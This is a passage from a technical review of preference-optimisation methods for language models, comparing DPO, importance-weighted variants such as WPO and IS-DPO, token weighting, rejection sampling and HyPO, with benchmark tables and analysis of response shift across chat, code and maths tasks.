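Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can learn from responses worse than its own, so the quality of the chosen response does not set a ceiling. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback after removing all responses by models about as strong or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0.

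An artificial experiment with the same model shows how this works. The model normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected response, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the two-heading response was the chosen one, and 6.1 when both responses had three headings. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone reduced the number to 4.4. DPO had trained the model to increase the number of headings, and it went far beyond the three in the chosen responses, as the formula with the exponent $1/\beta$ predicts. The experiment is also an example of harmful extrapolation, since 81 headings are far more than anyone would want.

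The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and changed only the preference data. One small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge label the pairs. When they checked, GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat.

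| Preference data | Chosen writer's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets performed as well as the original, whose responses came from models of up to 72 billion parameters and were labelled by GPT-4o. It also raised the average score of another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's original preference data. None of the Qwen responses came from the policy or its family, so DPO can produce a large gain without on-policy data.

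Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher to those of a worse one. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the loss cancel. The average update therefore points along the difference between the teachers' directions,

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the better and the worse teacher. The component of $v$ along the true direction is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however weak both are. The rest of $v$ is error, and it does little harm early on if it is unrelated to the student's own errors, which is typical in high dimensions.

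The gain can be tiny. In one example, the student has an accuracy of 79.5% and the teachers have accuracies of 66.7% and 59.7%. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, training for the ideal length raises the student's accuracy to only 79.6%, and further training lowers it again. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of them cancel and the student reaches 80.4%. This may be partly why two models from the same family make a good pair, since their shared habits of style would cancel in the same way.

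Contrast between the chosen and rejected responses was not always enough to improve the model. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairs of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. But when the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, DPO made Tülu worse than it was before training. The likelihood of both responses fell in these runs, and they suggest that the model was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own. This finding agrees with Tang and colleagues' result for pairs from a strong policy.

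These findings seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and found the quality of the chosen response decisive. Geng and colleagues found that quality mattered up to about the level of the model in training and very little beyond it. Some of the disagreement comes from what was measured. Pan and colleagues saw the largest effect on AlpacaEval, while the mathematics scores in their UltraFeedback runs varied by only about two points. They also selected their best responses with a reward model, so the selection reflected that model's stylistic biases, whereas Geng and colleagues used each writer's answers without selecting among them.

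### What published recipes add

Developers' choices also provide evidence, though it is weaker. Tülu 3, from 2024, used a fixed set of preference pairs. According to Geng and colleagues, strong models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers for about $10,000, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response. The developers then ran DPO on these pairs. OLMo 2 used nearly the same procedure.

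According to Matrenok and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3, also from 2024, ran several rounds of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, and before each round they updated the reference model and sampled new responses from it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* notes that training for Qwen3, from 2025, moved from outside responses to the model's own, but with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. None of these accounts includes importance weights.

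We cannot tell from such a model's success which part of its recipe was responsible. Each new round for Llama 3 brought a new reference model and more training along with the new responses, so we cannot infer from the finished model how one long run on fixed pairs would have turned out. Developers also choose methods for their cost or convenience, so leaving out importance weights does not mean they tried weighting and found it useless.

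Geng and colleagues made part of the missing comparison for Tülu 3. With the same starting model and prompts, training on response pairs from two small models worked as well as training on the original data, so that result did not require responses from strong models or GPT-4o's labels. It is still unknown whether training on new responses sampled regularly from Tülu itself would have beaten both datasets.

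## Trials of reweighting and other corrections

None of those published recipes used importance weights, but several research groups have tried weights, or substitutes for them, on preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues introduced the best-known method, weighted preference optimisation (WPO), in 2024. It uses only the policy's own probabilities for the responses in the data, so it can run on UltraFeedback, for which the samplers' probabilities are unavailable.

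### How WPO weights a pair

Zhou and colleagues start from a thought experiment. Pick a prompt from the dataset and let the current policy write two responses. If the dataset contains exactly that pair, keep it with its recorded label, and otherwise throw it away. After endless repetitions, each pair has turned up in proportion to the product of the policy's probabilities for its two responses. Nobody could run this procedure, because a model would almost never reproduce a text from the dataset word for word. But multiplying each pair's DPO loss by the same product gives the same average:

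$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log\sigma(m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and $w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The gradient treats the weights as constants, so the policy cannot lower its loss by making a difficult pair improbable.

In practice, WPO replaces the probability of each whole response with the per-token average that Zhou and colleagues also use to measure response shift. This greatly reduces the differences between weights. If two responses are each 200 tokens long, and the policy gives every token a probability of 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second, the first response is $2\times10^{19}$ times as likely as the second, but its weight is only 1.25 times as large.

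The next step, alignment, corrects for differences in the model's certainty between prompts. Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token drawn at random from the model at that position:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v}p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that on an open-ended prompt the model always splits its probability 50%, 30% and 20% between three tokens, and that on a factual prompt it splits it 90% and 10% between two. Long responses that the model itself writes then have typical weights of 0.36 and 0.72 without alignment, although both are perfectly on-policy. With alignment, the weights are 0.94 and 0.88. A simpler version, which divides by the probability of the likeliest token, gives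 0.71 and 0.80.

### Gains over DPO on outside data

Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a Mistral-7B model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They ran each method with five random seeds and used $\beta = 0.01$ for both DPO and WPO. The off-policy data were the UltraFeedback pairs. For the mixed data, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo also scored all six, and each pair combined a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard deviations in brackets.

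| Model and data | Before training | DPO | WPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, off-policy | 9.5 | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) | 3.8 |
| Llama-3, off-policy | 26.0 | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) | 5.6 |
| Mistral, mixed | 9.5 | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) | 4.1 |
| Llama-3, mixed | 26.0 | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) | 1.6 |

The first three gains are at least four times their standard errors. The last is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. If the weights compensate for response shift, the gain should shrink when the data include the model's own responses. The gain shrank for Llama-3 but not for Mistral.

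New data made far more difference than weighting. Moving from UltraFeedback to the mixed pairs raised DPO's win rate by 17.3 points for Mistral and 16.0 for Llama-3. These gains overstate the benefit of on-policy responses, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the new responses, selected the pairs and judged the benchmark. Still, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not close the gap to on-policy data.

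The choice of weights also mattered. For Mistral on UltraFeedback, the win rate was 22.0% without alignment, 23.0% with the simpler version and 24.4% with the full version, so alignment accounted for 2.4 points of the 3.8-point gain. Changing the loss from DPO to IPO helped about as much as weighting did. Unweighted IPO reached 25.0%, slightly above weighted DPO, and weighted IPO reached 29.4%.

### Why the rejected response matters most

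A proper correction for response shift needs a factor for each response in the pair. Zhou and colleagues tried each factor alone and found that weighting by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as full WPO, but weighting by the chosen response's probability did worse than WPO and, in most settings, worse than unweighted DPO.

They conclude that on-policy rejected responses matter more than on-policy chosen ones. The analysis of gradients suggests a possible reason. Lowering the probability of a rejected response that is already very improbable can take probability away from good responses. A weight based on the rejected response reduces the influence of pairs with such rejected responses, which would help even if the weighted data were no closer to the policy's own distribution.

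WPO was also more stable in long runs. When Mistral was trained for five epochs on UltraFeedback, DPO's results fell sharply after the second epoch, while WPO's stayed about the same. DPO's best result was still below WPO's.

WPO's gains on AlpacaEval did not extend to knowledge and reasoning. Its average on six tests of these abilities was below DPO's in all four comparisons, by 0.2 points for Mistral trained on off-policy data and by up to 1.4 points for Llama-3. On school mathematics, Llama-3 trained on the mixed data scored 66.7% with WPO and 75.1% with DPO.

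### The missing denominator

WPO uses only the numerator of the importance weight. Ackermann and colleagues point out that pairs already appear in the data in proportion to the sampler's probability of producing them. Weighting them by the policy's probability therefore gives an average over the product of the two distributions, which matches the policy's distribution only if the sampler was uniform.

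For example, suppose the sampler and the policy both write response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time. The data match the policy, so the true weights are all 1. WPO weights each response by the policy's probability, so it would multiply A's share by 0.9 and B's by 0.1. A would then make up 98.8% of the weighted sample, making this on-policy dataset less representative of the policy.

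This calculation uses raw probabilities. The aligned per-token weights are close to 1 for text that the policy wrote, so they remove most of the error in this case. But they still don't divide by the probability of the answer under the model that wrote it, so if another model writes a certain kind of answer very often, that kind remains over-represented. Ackermann and colleagues accept that a uniform sampler may be a reasonable assumption when nobody knows the real one.

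### A test on the model's own pairs

Ackermann and colleagues also ran their own comparison of WPO with DPO. According to their appendix, each SFT model generated the 278,496 training pairs itself, and a large reward model labelled them. The data were therefore on-policy at the first update, and response shift could come only from training. This test is very different from the one on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference responses, as judged by the same reward model.

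| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | +1.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | −0.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | +1.2 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | −1.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | −3.1 |

Ackermann and colleagues' results do not support the claim in their appendix that WPO "provides a consistent improvement" on DPO. WPO was worse in three of the six comparisons, and the average difference is 0.1 points. Only the first row of results averages several runs, and WPO's standard deviation there was 2.2 points, so most of the single-run differences could be noise.

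These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. When a model generates its own pairs, there is little initial mismatch to correct, and WPO's gains came mainly on data from other models. Ackermann and colleagues also used a $\beta$ of 0.1, ten times the value Zhou and colleagues used, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They implemented the length-normalised weights available in the public code. If those weights lacked alignment, they correspond to the version that gained only 1.4 points for Mistral.

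Zhou and colleagues found that WPO remained stable over five epochs. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, however, it deteriorated with longer training, as DPO did, so they stopped both after 100,000 samples. This disagreement is harder to explain, but WPO's stability may depend on the data or the settings.

### Retraining the reward model with weights

Ackermann and colleagues' own method corrects the reward model in reinforcement learning instead of the DPO loss. Training has several rounds:

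1. Fit a reward model to the SFT model's pairs.
2. Train the policy with PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute each old pair's importance weight under the new policy, and fit the reward model again with these weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset PPO's optimiser and its value network, which predicts future reward.
5. Continue with PPO, and repeat from the third step if there is another round.

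The method uses no new preference labels, and retraining the reward model takes little time compared with PPO. Three rounds took 653 minutes, while ordinary PPO with the same number of samples took 549.

The first test used a toy problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text. The reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, so it could be accurate in one region but not everywhere. With full, unflattened weights, the retrained model became accurate around the current policy. After three rounds, the policy came close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO stalled. The statistical theory describes this situation, in which the model is misspecified, coverage is good and there are few enough dimensions for the weights to stay manageable.

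With language models, three rounds beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six comparisons, by 3 to 28 points. For Pythia 1B on summaries, the average win rate over three seeds rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the large reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

But the method changes several things at once, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately in single runs with Pythia 1B:

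| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7 |

Changing only the KL reference gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the full method gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. The third round added 3.1 points, but it also changed the KL reference again.

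The size of the weights makes a large effect even less likely. With the cap of 10 and the exponent of 0.001 used in the main experiments, no pair could have a weight above 1.0023. The exponent also brings small ratios close to 1, so a ratio of 0.000035 becomes a weight of 0.99. Only a pair that had become $e^{300}$ times less likely would have a weight as low as 0.74. Long training might produce some such pairs, but most weights were probably close to equal.

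Ackermann and colleagues describe this exponent as roughly a geometric mean of the per-token ratios for responses of 106 tokens, but a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.009, nine times as large. They tried larger exponents in another set of single runs, where PPO scored 64.4%. With weighting, the win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, showing no relation to the strength of the weighting.

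The decisive control would be to refit the reward model without weights and keep all the other changes the same, but none of the reported runs does this. A refitted reward model could help even with equal weights, because its random errors would differ from those the policy had already learned to exploit. On the present evidence, most of the gain comes from moving the KL reference. *Humanline* likewise found that regularly updating the reference model helped close the gap between offline and online training.

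Moving the reference also lets the policy change more, so it might have the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by running PPO with several values of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ improved PPO, but PPO still did not perform as well as the full method.

### Clipped importance weights for DPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, put the full ratio into the DPO loss. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

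$$w(x,y_c,y_r) = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right).$$

The paper's formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes $\epsilon$ as an upper limit on the weights. The best limit in its tests was $\log\epsilon = 1$, which caps each pair's weight at about 2.7. Unlike the flattened weights of Ackermann and colleagues, these weights can fall almost to zero.

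Their argument concerns the KL penalty hidden in the DPO loss. For small margins, the loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8},$$

where $\rho$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term holds it back. If the pairs come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. If the pairs come from the reference model, this stops being true once the policy moves away, so the restraint weakens when the policy most needs it. Importance weights restore the match in expectation. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients stayed closely aligned at every $\beta$ with weights. Without weights, they could even point in opposing directions at small values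 of $\beta$.

The proof assumes that the reference model generated the response pairs. In UltraFeedback, other models generated them, so the weight's denominator is the wrong distribution. The weight then measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It equals 1 at the first update, however much the responses differ from the policy's own, so it does not correct the initial mismatch.

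Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts for two epochs, using a larger reward model as both labeller and judge. With the weakest penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, but IS-DPO and χPO avoided the decline. IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 and had the highest average win rate across the three values of $\beta$ tested.

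They also compared the methods on dialogue and general chat after one epoch at $\beta = 0.05$. The first two columns show win rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, averaged over three seeds. The other two show results for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Reward model as judge | GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
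| DPO with SFT loss | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.8 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.7 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

The gains of about three points over DPO on the dialogue data are larger than the variation between seeds, but the gain of 0.5 points on AlpacaEval is smaller than its sampling error. This fits the limits of the method, though a small model trained for one epoch might show little difference anyway.

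Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stability to a kind of automatic early stopping. Training makes the reference model's samples less likely on average, so the weights shrink. Once $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ reaches 5, the average log-weight of a pair from the reference model is −10, and a typical weight is about 0.00005. Most pairs then have almost no influence, and the policy stops changing.

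This is useful because the policy stops changing without the need for a validation set. But it stops because only a few pairs still carry weight, and coverage theory gives no reason to expect those pairs to represent the policy's new outputs. A team that already picks its best checkpoint by sampling and judging responses benefits less from this automatic stopping.

### Weights on individual tokens

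Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, also describe their method as importance sampling, but with a different target. They argue that DPO treats every token in a chosen response as equally good, even though some tokens contribute nothing or make the response worse. Their weights are meant to approximate an ideal dataset in which all tokens in the chosen responses have the same expected reward, and likewise for the rejected ones. This dataset's definition does not depend on the current policy, so even exact weights would not correct response shift.

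The method estimates each token's reward by comparing two models, $\pi^+$, which favours good responses, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones:

$$w_t = \exp\!\Big(\mu\,\min\big\{1.5,\;\max\{-0.5,\;\log p_t^{+} - \log p_t^{-}\}\big\}\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. The two models give the token the probabilities $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$, and the formula keeps their log-ratio between −0.5 and 1.5. A token can therefore have a weight between 0.61 and 4.5 in a chosen response, and between 0.22 and 1.65 in a rejected one. These weights multiply the tokens' log-ratios inside the DPO margin, whereas in WPO and IS-DPO a single weight multiplies the loss of the whole pair.

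Liu, Bai and colleagues obtained the two models in three ways: by using opposing prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and its harmful counterpart, by fine-tuning separately on the chosen and the rejected responses, and by running DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. On a safety dataset with Llama-2-7B, a safety classifier accepted 74.4% of responses after ordinary DPO. It accepted 75.9% with token weights from the prompted models, 89.6% with weights from the fine-tuned models and 96.7% with weights from the DPO models. Scores for helpfulness and general conversation changed little.

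A control with equal weights reached 74.9%, so the estimated weights caused the improvement. A second control, with random weights, reached only 21%. The paper gives the range of these random weights as −0.5 to 1.5. If that range is correct, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction, which makes this control less informative.

One result does bear on response shift. Token weights derived from opposing prompts added only 1.5 points on the original dataset. When the model wrote the training responses, the weights added 18.5 points, from 49.8% to 68.3%. Liu, Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between the dataset's text and the model's own. Prompting a model may give poor weights for individual tokens in text it would not have written.

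The best version produces large gains but needs two extra DPO runs before the final one. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that the method still assumes preferences between whole responses and only spreads the signal over the tokens. They instead define a preference between the two responses' next tokens at each position and correct for differences in the preceding tokens. Like the earlier method, theirs addresses which tokens deserve credit, regardless of who or what wrote them.

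### Selecting samples instead of weighting them

An earlier approach used probability ratios to choose training data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, wanted pairs from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which nobody can sample directly. Their method, RSO, first trains a ranking model on human preference pairs. The SFT model then writes 64 candidate responses to each prompt, and the method accepts a candidate with probability

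$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r$ is the ranking model's estimated reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. With their $\beta$ of 0.5, a candidate 0.5 below the best has a 37% chance, and one that is 2 below has a 1.8% chance. The process continues until it has eight responses. The ranking model then labels pairs of them, and the policy trains on these pairs with a DPO-type loss.

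$\beta$ controls how far the data move from the SFT model's outputs towards the responses the ranking model scores highest. A very small value keeps only those responses, and a very large one accepts everything the SFT model generates. The accepted responses all count equally, so no pair can dominate the loss, but most of the generated text goes unused.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues go too far in arguing that maximum likelihood requires pairs from $\pi^*$ because DPO estimates $\pi^*$. As they note, the formula for the preference probability holds whatever distribution the responses come from. With unlimited data, the choice of distribution changes the result only if the model is misspecified, and in that case it is an open question whether $\pi^*$ is a better choice than the current policy.

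In experiments with T5 models on Reddit summaries and dialogue, RSO beat DPO according to a reward model, other language models and human raters. However, DPO was trained directly on the human pairs, while RSO used new responses labelled by an 11-billion-parameter model. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of better sampling from that of a strong labeller. RSO also generates all its data before training, so the policy can still drift away from that data. Semi-online training can reduce this drift by generating new responses during training.

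### A penalty on fresh samples without labels

Weights and selection both try to make the training pairs more representative. HyPO, the method of Song and colleagues, leaves the pairs alone and restrains the policy elsewhere. At each step it computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of old pairs. It also has the current policy write new responses, which need no labels, and uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. The full loss is

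$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

A penalty on fresh samples from the policy addresses the coverage failure that reweighting cannot correct. If DPO moves probability to a kind of response missing from the preference pairs, such responses appear among the fresh samples. The penalty then makes them less likely if the reference model assigns them low probability. However, the penalty doesn't measure quality, so it also suppresses good responses that the reference model rarely produces.

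Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using three seeds and GPT-4 as judge.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The gain for the larger model is more than five times its standard error, and the gain for the smaller model is about twice its standard error. Over five epochs, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did. The divergences in the table are still large, so HyPO slows the policy's drift from the data but does not prevent it. Stopping DPO earlier or raising its $\beta$ might provide some of the benefit with less compute, but these experiments did not test either change.

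In their chat experiment, Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09, so in this experiment HyPO's penalty mainly protected abilities the model already had.

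### What each correction requires

The methods differ as much in what they require as in their results. The table includes online DPO for comparison.

| Method | Sampler's probabilities | New responses | New labels or scores | Additional models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | No | No | No | None |
| IS-DPO | Yes, for exact weights; uses the reference model's | No | No | None |
| Ackermann and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes, during PPO | Yes, from the reweighted reward model | Reward model, refitted each round |
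| TIS-DPO | No | No | No | Two contrasting models, or one model with two prompts |
| RSO | Only for its own candidates | Yes, 64 per prompt before training | Yes, from a ranking model | Ranking model |
| HyPO | No | Yes, at every step | No | None |
| Online DPO | No | Yes, at every step | Yes, at every step | Reward model or other judge |

Exact importance weights require the probabilities that the sampling model gave its responses. A team that generated its own pairs can compute these, but its data start out on-policy, so there is less initial shift to correct. The probabilities are usually unavailable for public data from many models, where the initial mismatch is greatest. WPO does not need them because it leaves out the weight's denominator, and its clearest gains came on such data.

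HyPO does not need the sampler's probabilities or a judge, but it has to generate text throughout training. A team that has enough compute for this could also score the new responses with a reward model, which would make the run online DPO. HyPO therefore makes most sense when compute is available but trustworthy labels are scarce, for example when labels must come from experts and a reward model trained on the old pairs would be unreliable on new kinds of answer.

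## When the mismatch matters in tasks other than chat

New responses are easier to label for some tasks than for others. A computer can test a program in seconds, but someone has to read a story to judge it. Tasks also differ in how narrow the range of good responses is and in how much the model differs from the author of the training data.

DPO can move probability to responses outside the data, which matters more when few responses are acceptable. A small change to a program often breaks it, while a small change to a good story is usually harmless. Suppose a program has 200 tokens that must all be right. A model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time writes a working program 82% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds only 13% of the time.

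| Task | Good responses | Automatic check | Author of typical offline pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | Many programs, each easily broken | Yes, by running tests | Contest entrants |
| Mathematics | One answer, several derivations | Yes, for the final answer | Textbooks or other models |
| Creative writing | Very many | No | Other models |
| Image description | Many wordings, limited by the picture | Partly, against lists of objects | The model, with outside corrections |
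| Text-to-speech | Fixed words, variable delivery | Partly, with a speech recogniser | Human speakers or a larger model |
| Web research | One short answer, many search routes | Yes, if the answer is known | An earlier version of the agent |

Most experiments outside chat cover one kind of task, and each uses its own models, data and measures. If DPO fails on code in one paper and succeeds on speech in another, the task is only one of many possible reasons for the difference.

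### Four kinds of request in one experiment

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared several kinds of request in one experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's responses or responses the model had written before training. The same reward model labelled both sets. They used GPT-4o mini to sort the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 into 16 categories and compared length-controlled win rates in four of them. The table gives the results for Llama.

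| Kind of request | Advantage of the model's own responses, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

Over the whole benchmark, the two sources had almost equal win rates, 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for the dataset's. An average over mixed prompts can hide opposite effects, which may be one reason why studies of chat disagree.

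The evidence for each category is limited, however, because an average category has only about 50 prompts. A win rate near 28% therefore has a sampling error of roughly 6 points if each prompt counts as a win or a loss. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the error somewhat, but the differences for writing and recommendations could easily be noise. The mathematics and coding scores also measure a judge's preferences rather than correctness, since nobody ran the programs or checked the answers.

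The experiment holds the loss, prompts and labeller fixed, but not the quality of the responses. UltraFeedback's answers came from 17 models, some much weaker than Llama 3.1. If those models were particularly bad at mathematics and code, Llama's own solutions would be better training material for those tasks for that reason alone. Separating the effect of quality from that of distribution mismatch would require solutions from other sources that are as good as Llama's own.

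Training on an equal mixture of the two sources gave the best overall results. Across UltraFeedback and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the mixture beat the single sources by an average of 6.0 points for Tülu and 3.0 for Llama. (The gain of 6.03 points in the paper's abstract is the average for Tülu alone.)

Li and Khashabi also trained Llama on subsets of UltraFeedback containing 10% to 50% of the pairs. Keeping the pairs most probable under the starting model, which is a crude form of weighting for response shift, worked less well than keeping those with the highest total reward, except when they kept half the data.

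### Programs that have to pass tests

Offline DPO had its worst result in an early comparison on code. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Code Llama 34B, a programming model from 2023. They made preference pairs from the correct and incorrect programs in CodeContests, a dataset of competition problems. At test time, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and they ran hidden tests on up to ten of those that passed the public examples.

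On APPS, another set of programming problems, they tested iterative DPO instead. The model wrote five programs per problem, and test cases determined which were correct. If all five failed, a solution from the dataset became the chosen response. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with five attempts per problem on APPS.

| Method | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
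|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Offline DPO | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO | 22.4 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

After one epoch of offline DPO, the model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Response shift is a plausible cause, since people wrote the programs in the preference pairs, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Iterative DPO used the model's own programs and almost perfect labels, and it also left the model worse than before. The same happened on APPS with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

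Similarity between the preferred and rejected responses may also contribute. A correct and an incorrect program for the same problem can share most of their text, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO on very similar responses can lower the probability of both. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Training settings also had a large effect on PPO's results. A model trained with basic PPO and a batch size of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the share it solved before training. Normalising the advantage estimates, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%. That 26-point gain is more than twice the gap between tuned PPO and iterative DPO. The comparison between the two methods cannot show that DPO is unsuited to code in general.

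Xu and colleagues used safety dialogues to test the effect of fine-tuning a model on the preference dataset before DPO. After DPO without this step, a Llama-2-7B model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, the rate rose to 71.8%, and its helpfulness score rose from −4.19 to −1.62. They attribute the gain to a smaller shift between the model and the data, but fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches a model to give safe answers. The same step improved helpfulness about as much with PPO, which trains a model on its own responses (2.8 points, compared with 2.6 for DPO).

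Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the share of safe answers to 99.9%. Xu and colleagues reached 95.8% without new responses, by removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. Much of the problem in this dataset therefore came from which answers the pairs compared.

### Mathematics with stored and fresh solutions

Answers in mathematics can also be checked automatically, but regenerated data have worked much better there. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online DPO matched online DPO, and both clearly beat offline DPO. An automatic check is therefore not enough to predict whether iterative DPO will succeed.

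*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares training on stored and fresh solutions, without preference pairs. The training was meant to shorten a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions without reducing their accuracy. One version continually sampled new training solutions from the current policy. The other used the same fine-tuning loss but trained for one epoch on a stored dataset in each of seven iterations, which together corresponded to 350 on-policy steps.

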